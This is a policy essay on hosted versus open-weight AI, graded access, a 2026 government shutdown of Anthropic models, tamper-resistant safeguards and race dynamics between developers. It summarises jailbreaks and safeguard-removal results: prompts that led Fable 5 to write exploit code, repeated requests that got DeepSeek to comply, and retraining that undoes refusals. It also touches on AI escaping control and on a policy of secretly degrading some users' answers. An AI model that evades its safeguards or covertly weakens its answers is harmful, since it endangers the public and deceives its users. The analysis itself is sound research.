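Providers can also divide access by risk, giving most customers a restricted model and approved users one with fewer safeguards. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block many requests about cybersecurity and biology. It gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, only to organisations it had invited into its Project Glasswing programme, for use in defending computer systems.

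Graded access gives defenders a head start. An AI that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so it makes sense to give it first to those who maintain important systems. Graded access also keeps Fable's other abilities widely available, whereas a provider with only one version might have to withhold the whole model.

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos in June 2026, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. Choosing these companies is defensible because billions of people depend on their software, but they are also among the richest in the world. An independent security researcher or a small hospital may need the same ability and find it much harder to get an invitation. Ordinary programmers face problems too, because classifiers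 sometimes mistake routine debugging for an attack.

The approved group could be broader, since a programme for defending computer networks does not equip the auditors and legislators whom Davidson and colleagues wanted to keep watch on those in power. The provider, or the government behind it, also decides who counts as trustworthy and can favour its friends. *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) raises a similar objection to proposals for government-backed management of frontier AI, warning that they could let the few companies that build it define the dangers and write the rules.

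### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter ordering it to keep both models from every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not cover Americans, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its older models on.

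The letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

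Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In its tests, weaker models such as its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same code. It warned that if the government applied this standard to everyone, nearly all new models would have to stay off the market. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not compare its account with the government's. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely basis was a 2018 law that allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but never on this scale.

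Some observers suspected a political motive. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a Pentagon contract. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also reports the opposite view, that Anthropic had advertised its model as dangerous and should not have been surprised when a government believed it. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

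On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Fable 5 returned the next day, but customers gained no new right to keep using it. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and compute for research.

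Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off, and the Commerce Department could make it do so. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and none of them had a say in whether it was turned off. Many Americans lost access even though the order allowed them to use it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a continuing risk that the government could turn off the company's models whenever it chose.

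The same power would have been valuable if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared. Anthropic withdrew a frontier model worldwide within hours, which nobody could do with a model that people had already downloaded. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, and it asked for a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

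### What protects a customer from her provider

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has argued for decades that AI should be widely distributed, agreed with Zuckerberg's stated goal. But he distinguished a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licences, he wrote, Meta keeps the power even though it has distributed access. He compared this to "home ownership in a company town" (quoted in Shimabukuro, 2026). Karryl Trajano and Brendan Luyt argue in a Lowy Institute article that distributing AI through a private company could strengthen that company. They note that Zuckerberg defended subsidised Facebook access in developing countries in 2015 as a matter of social and economic rights, but that Facebook turned out to be the main beneficiary.

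This objection is largely right, but it can understate what access does. A journalist using a good hosted AI can still expose a corrupt minister, and a small firm using one can still take business from a large one. Access gives these people real power over others, though not over the company that hosts the model. Defenders of hosted access can also argue that customers don't need to own a model if they are protected from the company that does.

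Competition is one such protection. If several companies offer similar models, a customer whose provider censors her or raises its prices can switch to another, and the risk of losing her may discourage the provider from doing either. During the June shutdown, people could still use GPT-5.5. But competition offers little protection against a government with authority over all the competitors. On the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the US government. A foreign hospital that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would have gained little independence from that government. Having providers in several countries would help more, if their models were good enough.

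Customers can leave more easily if they can take their data with them. An agent that has worked for someone for years has accumulated information about her contacts, habits and unfinished projects, and starting again with a rival could take her months. A law could require providers to export this information in a form that other companies' agents can read. This would work well for notes and conversation histories, but less well for anything the provider had trained into the model's weights, because the customer could not take the weights.

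The law could also treat AI as an essential service. Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026) reports that Altman compared it to electricity or water, saying that people will buy intelligence "from us on a meter". Customers could have a right to notice, reasons and an appeal before a provider cuts them off, except in emergencies. This right would also need to bind the government, since Anthropic was obeying a government order in June. Officials might have to publish their reasons within days and persuade a court to extend any shutdown. These rules could have forced the government to show its evidence well before the eighteenth day, though they would not have kept Fable 5 running on the first night.

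All these protections would make customers much harder to mistreat, but customers would still know little about the models that a company uses internally and has not released. Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves, yet Meta does not limit how long it may use a new model before the public gets it. Customers cannot discover a gap between internal and public models by comparing chatbots, so somebody independent of the company would need a legal right to inspect it.

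## Models that people can download and run themselves

The order that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 could not have shut down a model that people had already downloaded. The US government could have told the developer to stop distributing it and punished Americans who kept using it, but a hospital in Kenya with a copy on its own machines would have kept using it.

Holding the weights also gives people privacy, because their questions never leave their own computers. They can alter the model too. The hospital could train it further on local medical records, and a researcher could study its internal workings, which companies rarely allow with hosted models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, does some of its safety research this way. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that an open-weight model is a dependable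 base for other work, since the developer cannot change or retire it.

These freedoms also remove most of the safeguards of a hosted model. The developer cannot see people's questions, so it cannot look for signs of misuse. Nobody can ban a user or recall the model, and anyone able to retrain it for medicine can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. For models with dangerous capabilities, AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

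Attackers often do not need to retrain the model. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. They published the study for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but AISI has no such interest and also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of Chinese models. Z.ai and DeepSeek could train their models to refuse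 more firmly, but this would stop only people who did not bother to retrain them.

### The case of the dissident

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes an activist in a country such as Iran or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest and needs AI to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, her government can ask the company for them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. She may not even be able to subscribe, because hosted services generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which by Gladstein's account excludes billions of people. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI, and has seen them build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

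The private mode that Zuckerberg promises would answer only part of this, and she would have to take Meta's word for it.

Gladstein overstates some of his case. He writes that no one can stop a person from downloading a model, but a government can block the websites that offer models. It would have a much harder time stopping people from sharing copies on portable drives. The police can seize an activist's laptop, and they can download the same model and run far more copies of it than the activist can. Gladstein accepts that authoritarian states use AI for surveillance and censorship, and argues that this is why activists need it. He may be right, but examples of activists who benefited cannot show whether activists or these states gain more overall.

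He also admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need, and that running a capable model at home is still at an early stage.

### The memory a large model needs

A computer has to hold all of a model's weights (also called parameters) in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. Programmers can save space by rounding each weight to 4 bits, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. A model with a trillion weights then needs 500 gigabytes (4 trillion bits, at 8 bits per byte), plus memory for the conversation itself.

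The best open-weight models are larger still. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, which would need 1,500 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model would need at least seven chips and Kimi at least nineteen.

At 4 bits each, 2 billion parameters take up a gigabyte. A good laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, 8 of which it needs for everything else, could therefore hold a model of up to 48 billion parameters. That is less than a twentieth of the size of the trillion-parameter model and under 2 per cent of the size of Kimi. Small models improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models which fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. But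 most laptops are weaker than a computer with such a card, so the models on the activist's own machine would probably be further behind.

Most people who want the strongest open-weight models will therefore have to rent a machine or use a company that runs the model for them. They lose some of the independence that made open weights attractive, because the company that owns the machine can cut them off, a government can order it to do so, and the company may be able to see what they are doing. They are still better off than subscribers to Fable 5, because many companies can run the same open-weight model, and a customer who loses one host can take her altered copy to another. Hosts also compete on price. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack on a computer network cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

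A newspaper or a human rights group could also buy a suitable machine and share it among people who trust one another. That would restore most of the privacy, though a single raid could expose everyone who shares the machine.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models can limit a concentration of power only if they are reasonably close in ability to the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

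Several well-known open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind comparable closed models when they were released. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

Open-weight models lag somewhat further behind in cybersecurity. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, and Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the general and cybersecurity figures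 are not directly comparable.

In the summer, AISI had estimated the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks that test particular skills, and nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

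The true gap in usefulness may be wider than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. When Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, the kind of task the closed ones handled best.

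All of these comparisons also start from the day a company released its closed model. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company's customers are some months behind its staff, and people who rely on open weights are even further behind.

### Using the gap to prepare

The gap between hosted and downloadable models could be a compromise between concentrated and distributed control. Companies would at first offer a new capability only through hosted access, and some months later everyone could download models that have it. The leading companies would have a temporary advantage, and society could use the months to prepare for misuse. In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called such periods "adaptation buffers". A buffer starts when a frontier model first shows a capability and ends when that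 capability is widely available. Toner argued that governments should use this time to build defences, since they are unlikely to stop the spread permanently.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Blanco (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The defenders therefore had about four months before a comparable model was available for anyone to download.

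Whether four months is enough depends on how long the repairs take. If the gap is six months, and defenders need one month to get access to the new model and four more to find and repair the flaws, they finish with a month to spare. If the gap is three months, attackers have two months to exploit flaws that remain unrepaired. After defenders find a vulnerability, someone still has to write the fix and users have to install it.

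Even when everything else goes well, defenders can fail at the last step, which is getting the fix to users. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before it sends the updated browser to its 200 million users, and a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3 could do this by itself for six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Faster updates would have given those users lasting protection, which a longer gap between closed and open models would not.

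The months that open-weight models take to catch up may be far too short a time to prepare for biological threats. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that capable models could help people quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic viruses. In July 2026 he wrote for Anthropic that defending against such viruses would take years even in the best case, citing the American programme that produced the first Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, society would have to prepare before any model had this capability, or keep it out of open-weight models for much longer than the present gap.

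Faster AI research would make the buffer less useful both for restraining the leader and for giving defenders time to prepare. In Davidson's fast case, an open-weight model four months behind the leader would be behind by as much progress as takes three years at today's pace. That is too far behind to restrain the leader, and defenders would have only four months to prepare for everything that progress made possible. Secrecy also shortens the buffer, because outsiders cannot begin to prepare for a capability that a company has not disclosed.

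A developer can lengthen the buffer a little by offering hosted access before it publishes the weights, so that outsiders can test the model while there is still time to withdraw it. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, 12 days later (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. That work does not seem to have accomplished much, since Anthropic's testers easily got past the resulting safeguards.

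The feared wave of attacks has not appeared so far. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights were released. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The absence of reported attacks is some evidence for his view, but a month is a short time and attackers rarely disclose which tools they used.

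### Safeguards that survive tampering

Society would need less time to prepare if developers could leave dangerous knowledge out of a model so thoroughly that later training could not easily restore it. But developers usually add safeguards at the end of training, and the knowledge stays in the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps of further training, and often far fewer.

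O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning biology relevant to weapons by filtering documents about it out of a large collection of ordinary training text. The full filter first used a list of keywords to pick out documents that contained at least two suspicious terms, and let the others, more than 90 per cent, through without further checks. A small AI classifier then read the documents that had been picked out and discarded those that looked dangerous. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that went into training the model. The team also tried a stronger version that discarded everything the keywords caught, about 8 to 9 per cent of all documents.

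The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on either filtered or unfiltered text. Then they attacked the models by training them further on the kind of biology text they had filtered out, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models still knew much less about these topics than the unfiltered one, and they withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the earlier kinds of safeguard. On tests of unrelated knowledge, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

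A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A second method, which scrambles the model's handling of such text, helped with this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, an attacker who can find the right documents may not need the model much. A more capable model might still help him understand them. The researchers' largest attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, which a small group could easily manage, and a better-funded group could mount much larger ones.

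Filtering also removes knowledge from everybody, including vaccine researchers. A developer who wanted to serve both these researchers and the general public would have to train two expensive models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a way to get both models from a single training run. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) had explored a similar idea, steering risky knowledge into a set of parameters that a developer could remove.

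Roland and colleagues add small modules to the layers of an ordinary model, one for each sensitive subject. If the main part of a layer is *E*₁ and the modules are *E*₂ to *E*ₙ, the layer's output for an input *x* is

*E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*),

where each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, the virology module always learns from the text, but the main part learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. With four modules there are 2⁴, or 16, possible combinations. A company could run the complete model for approved virologists on its own computers, and delete the virology module from the version that it lets people download. It would have to delete the module outright, because anyone with the weights could turn an inactive one back on.

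The tests covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked almost as well as never training on the subject, and the removal was more thorough in larger models. When only half of the training text had labels, the method worked better than filtering. On the forbidden subjects, models with the module deleted then performed about as well as an ordinary model given 60 per cent of the training, while filtered models matched one given 85 per cent. Much of the 60 per cent probably reflects a general command of language rather than knowledge of those subjects.

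It is much too early to rely on this way of deleting dangerous knowledge. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a stronger attacker to recover some of it. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also 600 times the size of their largest model. They acknowledge that some dangerous abilities may be impossible to separate from useful ones because they overlap so much. This seems a particular problem for hacking, because a model that is very good at finding mistakes in code will find the ones that attackers can use.

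Results from different research groups are hard to compare because each group chooses its own attacks and metrics. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis and offers a common set of tests, applied to 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. But even a method that passed every test would protect people only if developers used it. A single developer who published an equally capable model without it would undo much of the benefit of other developers using it.

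### The dispute of July 2026

By the summer of 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by US companies. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argued against restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signers, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI. (Gladstein's question in November, why the top American AI companies oppose open weights, is therefore too sweeping.)

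The letter argues that open weights let a small company or a university build on an advanced model without paying for the training, and that customers who hold a model cannot be locked in to one provider. It also argues that if everyone depends on a few closed models, a failure or break-in at one company affects many people, and outsiders may not be able to see what went wrong. With open weights, many researchers can look for flaws. The signers acknowledge that the developer cannot control released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need capable models too, and ask for protections against "real and demonstrated harms".

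Many signers would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open-weight models, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, and hundreds of smaller companies build products on free models. Anthropic, which did not sign, has the opposite interest because free models compete with the models it sells access to.

Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and did not want one. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed keeping powerful chips out of China and stopping rivals from training models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale. He also wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment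 risks before any sufficiently capable model is released, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly over evidence. The signers were confident that openness helps people develop safeguards and that wide access favours defenders. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted testers to find out before each release.

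The letter's standard of demonstrated harm works well for a product that its maker can recall. With an open-weight model, the demonstration might be an attack, and by then it would be too late to take back the copies. That is a strong reason to test these models before release. However, testers would have to judge an open-weight model as an attacker would use it, after retraining, while they could fairly judge a hosted model with its safeguards on. Two equally capable models could then get different results, and the rule might in effect ban the strongest open-weight models. This would not necessarily be unfair, because the difference in risk is real, but it would give a great deal of power to whoever set the pass mark. After the secret order of June, nobody can assume that a government would use that power openly.

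An American law would also have little power over a developer in Beijing. Amodei says testing would have to be worldwide to be effective, and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thinks such an agreement may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China as well.

### Dependence on Chinese developers

People who use open-weight models to stay independent now depend largely on Chinese companies. Without Chinese models, the gap between the best open and closed models would nearly double, from about three months to about six, according to Raschka's figures.

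These companies have business reasons to give their weights away. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it ran out of computing power. Once other companies had the weights, they could run the model on their own machines and spread it much further than Moonshot could. But a company with more chips might prefer to keep its customers to itself.

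The Chinese government could also stop Chinese developers from publishing model weights. It already restricts the export of some technologies. If it extended those controls to advanced models, developers might need official permission to publish new weights, and the government could refuse it for models it considered strategically important.

Nobody in Beijing could take back the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people already have, but those people cannot build its successor. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights and the closed models kept improving, a model that was three months behind the closed ones in December 2026 would be at least fifteen months behind a year later. The activist could still use it to plan her protest in private, but she would have a much harder time against a police force with the newest models.

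## Many developers instead of one

People who run downloaded models still depend on somebody to train new ones. If several independent organisations can do that, no single company or government can cut off the supply of new models. But every extra developer is another competitor with a reason to hurry, and another place from which someone could steal a powerful model.

Some plans for governing AI would merge the leading Western developers into a single project, usually one close to the US government. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, compares such a project with several rival ones. Forethought calls the comparison a rough research note. It leans against a merger and thinks nobody should be confident that one would be good. Forethought also later published *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two works are not independent evidence about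 the dangers of concentrated power.

### Would a single project race less?

A company that expects a rival to release a better model next month has a reason to cut short its safety tests. Merging Western companies would reduce this pressure between them, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Forethought points out that teams inside one big project may also compete, and that a government could regulate separate companies instead of merging them. Rivals also have reasons to look for faults in one another's models, and to build safer ones if customers can tell the difference. Customers can often recognize bad advice from a model, but not that its developer skipped a test for hidden loyalties.

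The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips, it might gain a longer lead, which would let it slow down when AI becomes dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying to hold back the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A large official project might also be slow and bureaucratic. A government that had justified the merger as the way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, however far ahead it was.

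A simpler argument for having fewer developers does not depend on racing. Small risks add up across developers, as they do across the holders of a dangerous model. If each of five projects has a 5 per cent chance of building an AI that escapes control and causes a catastrophe, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23 per cent. The failures probably would not be independent, since developers use similar methods and read the same research. If all their AIs have the same flaw, as Bostrom feared, a fifth project adds little risk but also little protection.

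### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to work out how competition might affect safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

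A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, when teams don't mind losing, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score in the race, which may decide the outcome when µ is small but makes little difference when µ is large.

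Consider teams that do not know how capable anyone is, themselves included. If they all choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

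*s* = µ/(*en*) if µ < *en*, and *s* = 1 otherwise.

Enmity and the number of teams matter here only through their product, so halving either one has the same benefit.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, it chooses *s* = *x*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1, where *K* = *en* − *e* + 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*K*) if µ < *K*, and *K*^*n*/((*n* + 1)µ^*n*) if µ is larger. If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its choice depends only on its lead Δ over the runner-up. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ < *e*, and if µ is larger, it is that expression plus (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*).

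These formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum, *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two throughout the table. At lower enmity, five teams can be safer than two if each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

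More knowledge never reduces the risk in the table and often increases it, because a leader who can see a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. This is a reason to doubt that developers should disclose what their systems can do, which Davidson and colleagues want them to do. But the model has no regulator, and disclosure can help a regulator insist on precautions.

The results depend heavily on a few other assumptions. In the model, only the first AI counts, so a team that finishes second gets nothing. Teams have less reason to take risks in a market where followers can still sell good products. The model also assumes that complete precautions remove all danger and that a team without rivals would always take them, so a merger of all the teams is perfectly safe by assumption. A real merged project might be as careful as possible and still not know how to control what it had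 built.

In the model, any AI that works also counts as a success, even if its owner uses it to rule everyone else. Enmity partly reflects this problem, since people who expect a rival to dominate them have good reason to fear losing. If the losers were sure to keep their freedom and a share of the benefits, *e* would fall, and the race would become safer without any merger. I would not read the percentages as estimates of real risk, but this effect is a good reason to care how the winner would treat everyone else.

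### Theft, internal checks and the winner's power

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on them, probably with the government's best protection, but it would be a much more attractive target. Forethought expects a merger to do more to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has both the skill and a strong motive to steal the model weights. Stopping ordinary thieves would still reduce proliferation. But the government could get some of the same benefit by imposing strict security rules on several companies. A merged project that grew very large would also have more staff and buildings to protect.

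Internal checks would probably be weaker in a merged project. A researcher who objects to what one company is doing can now leave for another, which has the expertise and a commercial reason to expose its rival. With one project, few outsiders would know enough to discover a hidden loyalty in its models. The law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media, and could require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought objects that the project could break these rules more easily than companies can escape competition, and has not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop a project with huge power from ignoring them.

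The paper's main argument against a merger is the power the winner would have. Companies that compete for customers have to sell them good models, whereas a monopoly could keep its best models for itself. A single project would probably also work more closely with the White House, since a president has limited time to divide among several projects.

Separate companies may be less independent of the government than this argument assumes. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted their newest models because the government wanted them to.

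Forethought also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher, or who doubts that several companies can keep their weights secure, could accept most of its analysis and still favour a merger.

Rising costs may reduce the number of developers, but they need not reduce it to one. If advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. A bigger danger is that one developer pulls so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. The leader might also have to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods). If training compute grows fivefold a year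 and better methods triple its effectiveness each year, a tenfold gap is a lead of about ten months. Rivals could tolerate that lead at today's pace, though each sale would create another place from which the weights could be stolen.

Some arrangements fall between a monopoly and open competition. A central project might do only the initial training and safety testing, then pass models to several companies to adapt and sell. Or several developers might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) looks at a project that several governments would run together. All of these depend on competent and honest government, as does regulating separate companies. Forethought's view is that good and bad versions of each arrangement differ more than the arrangements differ from each other, which seems right to me.

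### Developers that are not companies

The choice between one company and several leaves out scientists who work for none of them. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, published in the summer of 2026, calls for a "research commons" in which people from many institutions would share enough compute and staff to work at the frontier. Governments, charities and companies would pay for it. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but he doesn't think this means a few companies should decide who may do research on it. He cites an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski argues that its deeper mistake was to assume it had the right to make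 that decision.

Konwinski compares the commons to the internet, which grew because its early designers let anyone build on its basic protocols. The comparison is only partly apt, because copying a protocol costs almost nothing, while each new frontier model needs chips and electricity, and he puts its full cost in the billions of dollars. He admits that the commons would have less money than the largest companies, but hopes this will lead its researchers to methods the companies overlook. A laboratory behind the frontier can do little to restrain the leader directly, but it could train independent experts who can judge the companies' claims. Konwinski does not explain who would decide which models the commons trains, or who could stop it from publishing something dangerous.

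A smaller project called Marin already does its research in public, including its code, experiments and training logs. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced what it called the largest open, live training run in history, due to finish its main stage on 1 December. The model has 535 billion parameters, uses 23 billion of them at a time, and was planned to train on 18 trillion tokens. The team also published a prediction of the model's test score in advance, so that outsiders could check how well the team understood its own methods. However, the foundation of Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and his wife Lori donated the compute, so Marin's independence from the big AI companies depends on donated compute.

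Public money could make that support more reliable. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, has proposed a network of publicly overseen laboratories. If one laboratory made a serious mistake, or its government tried to misuse it, the others would still have advanced AI of their own. Public oversight could also give citizens some say in what the laboratories build. But a laboratory that needs a government's money is poorly placed to resist that government, so it matters a good deal whether the laboratories answer to different governments.

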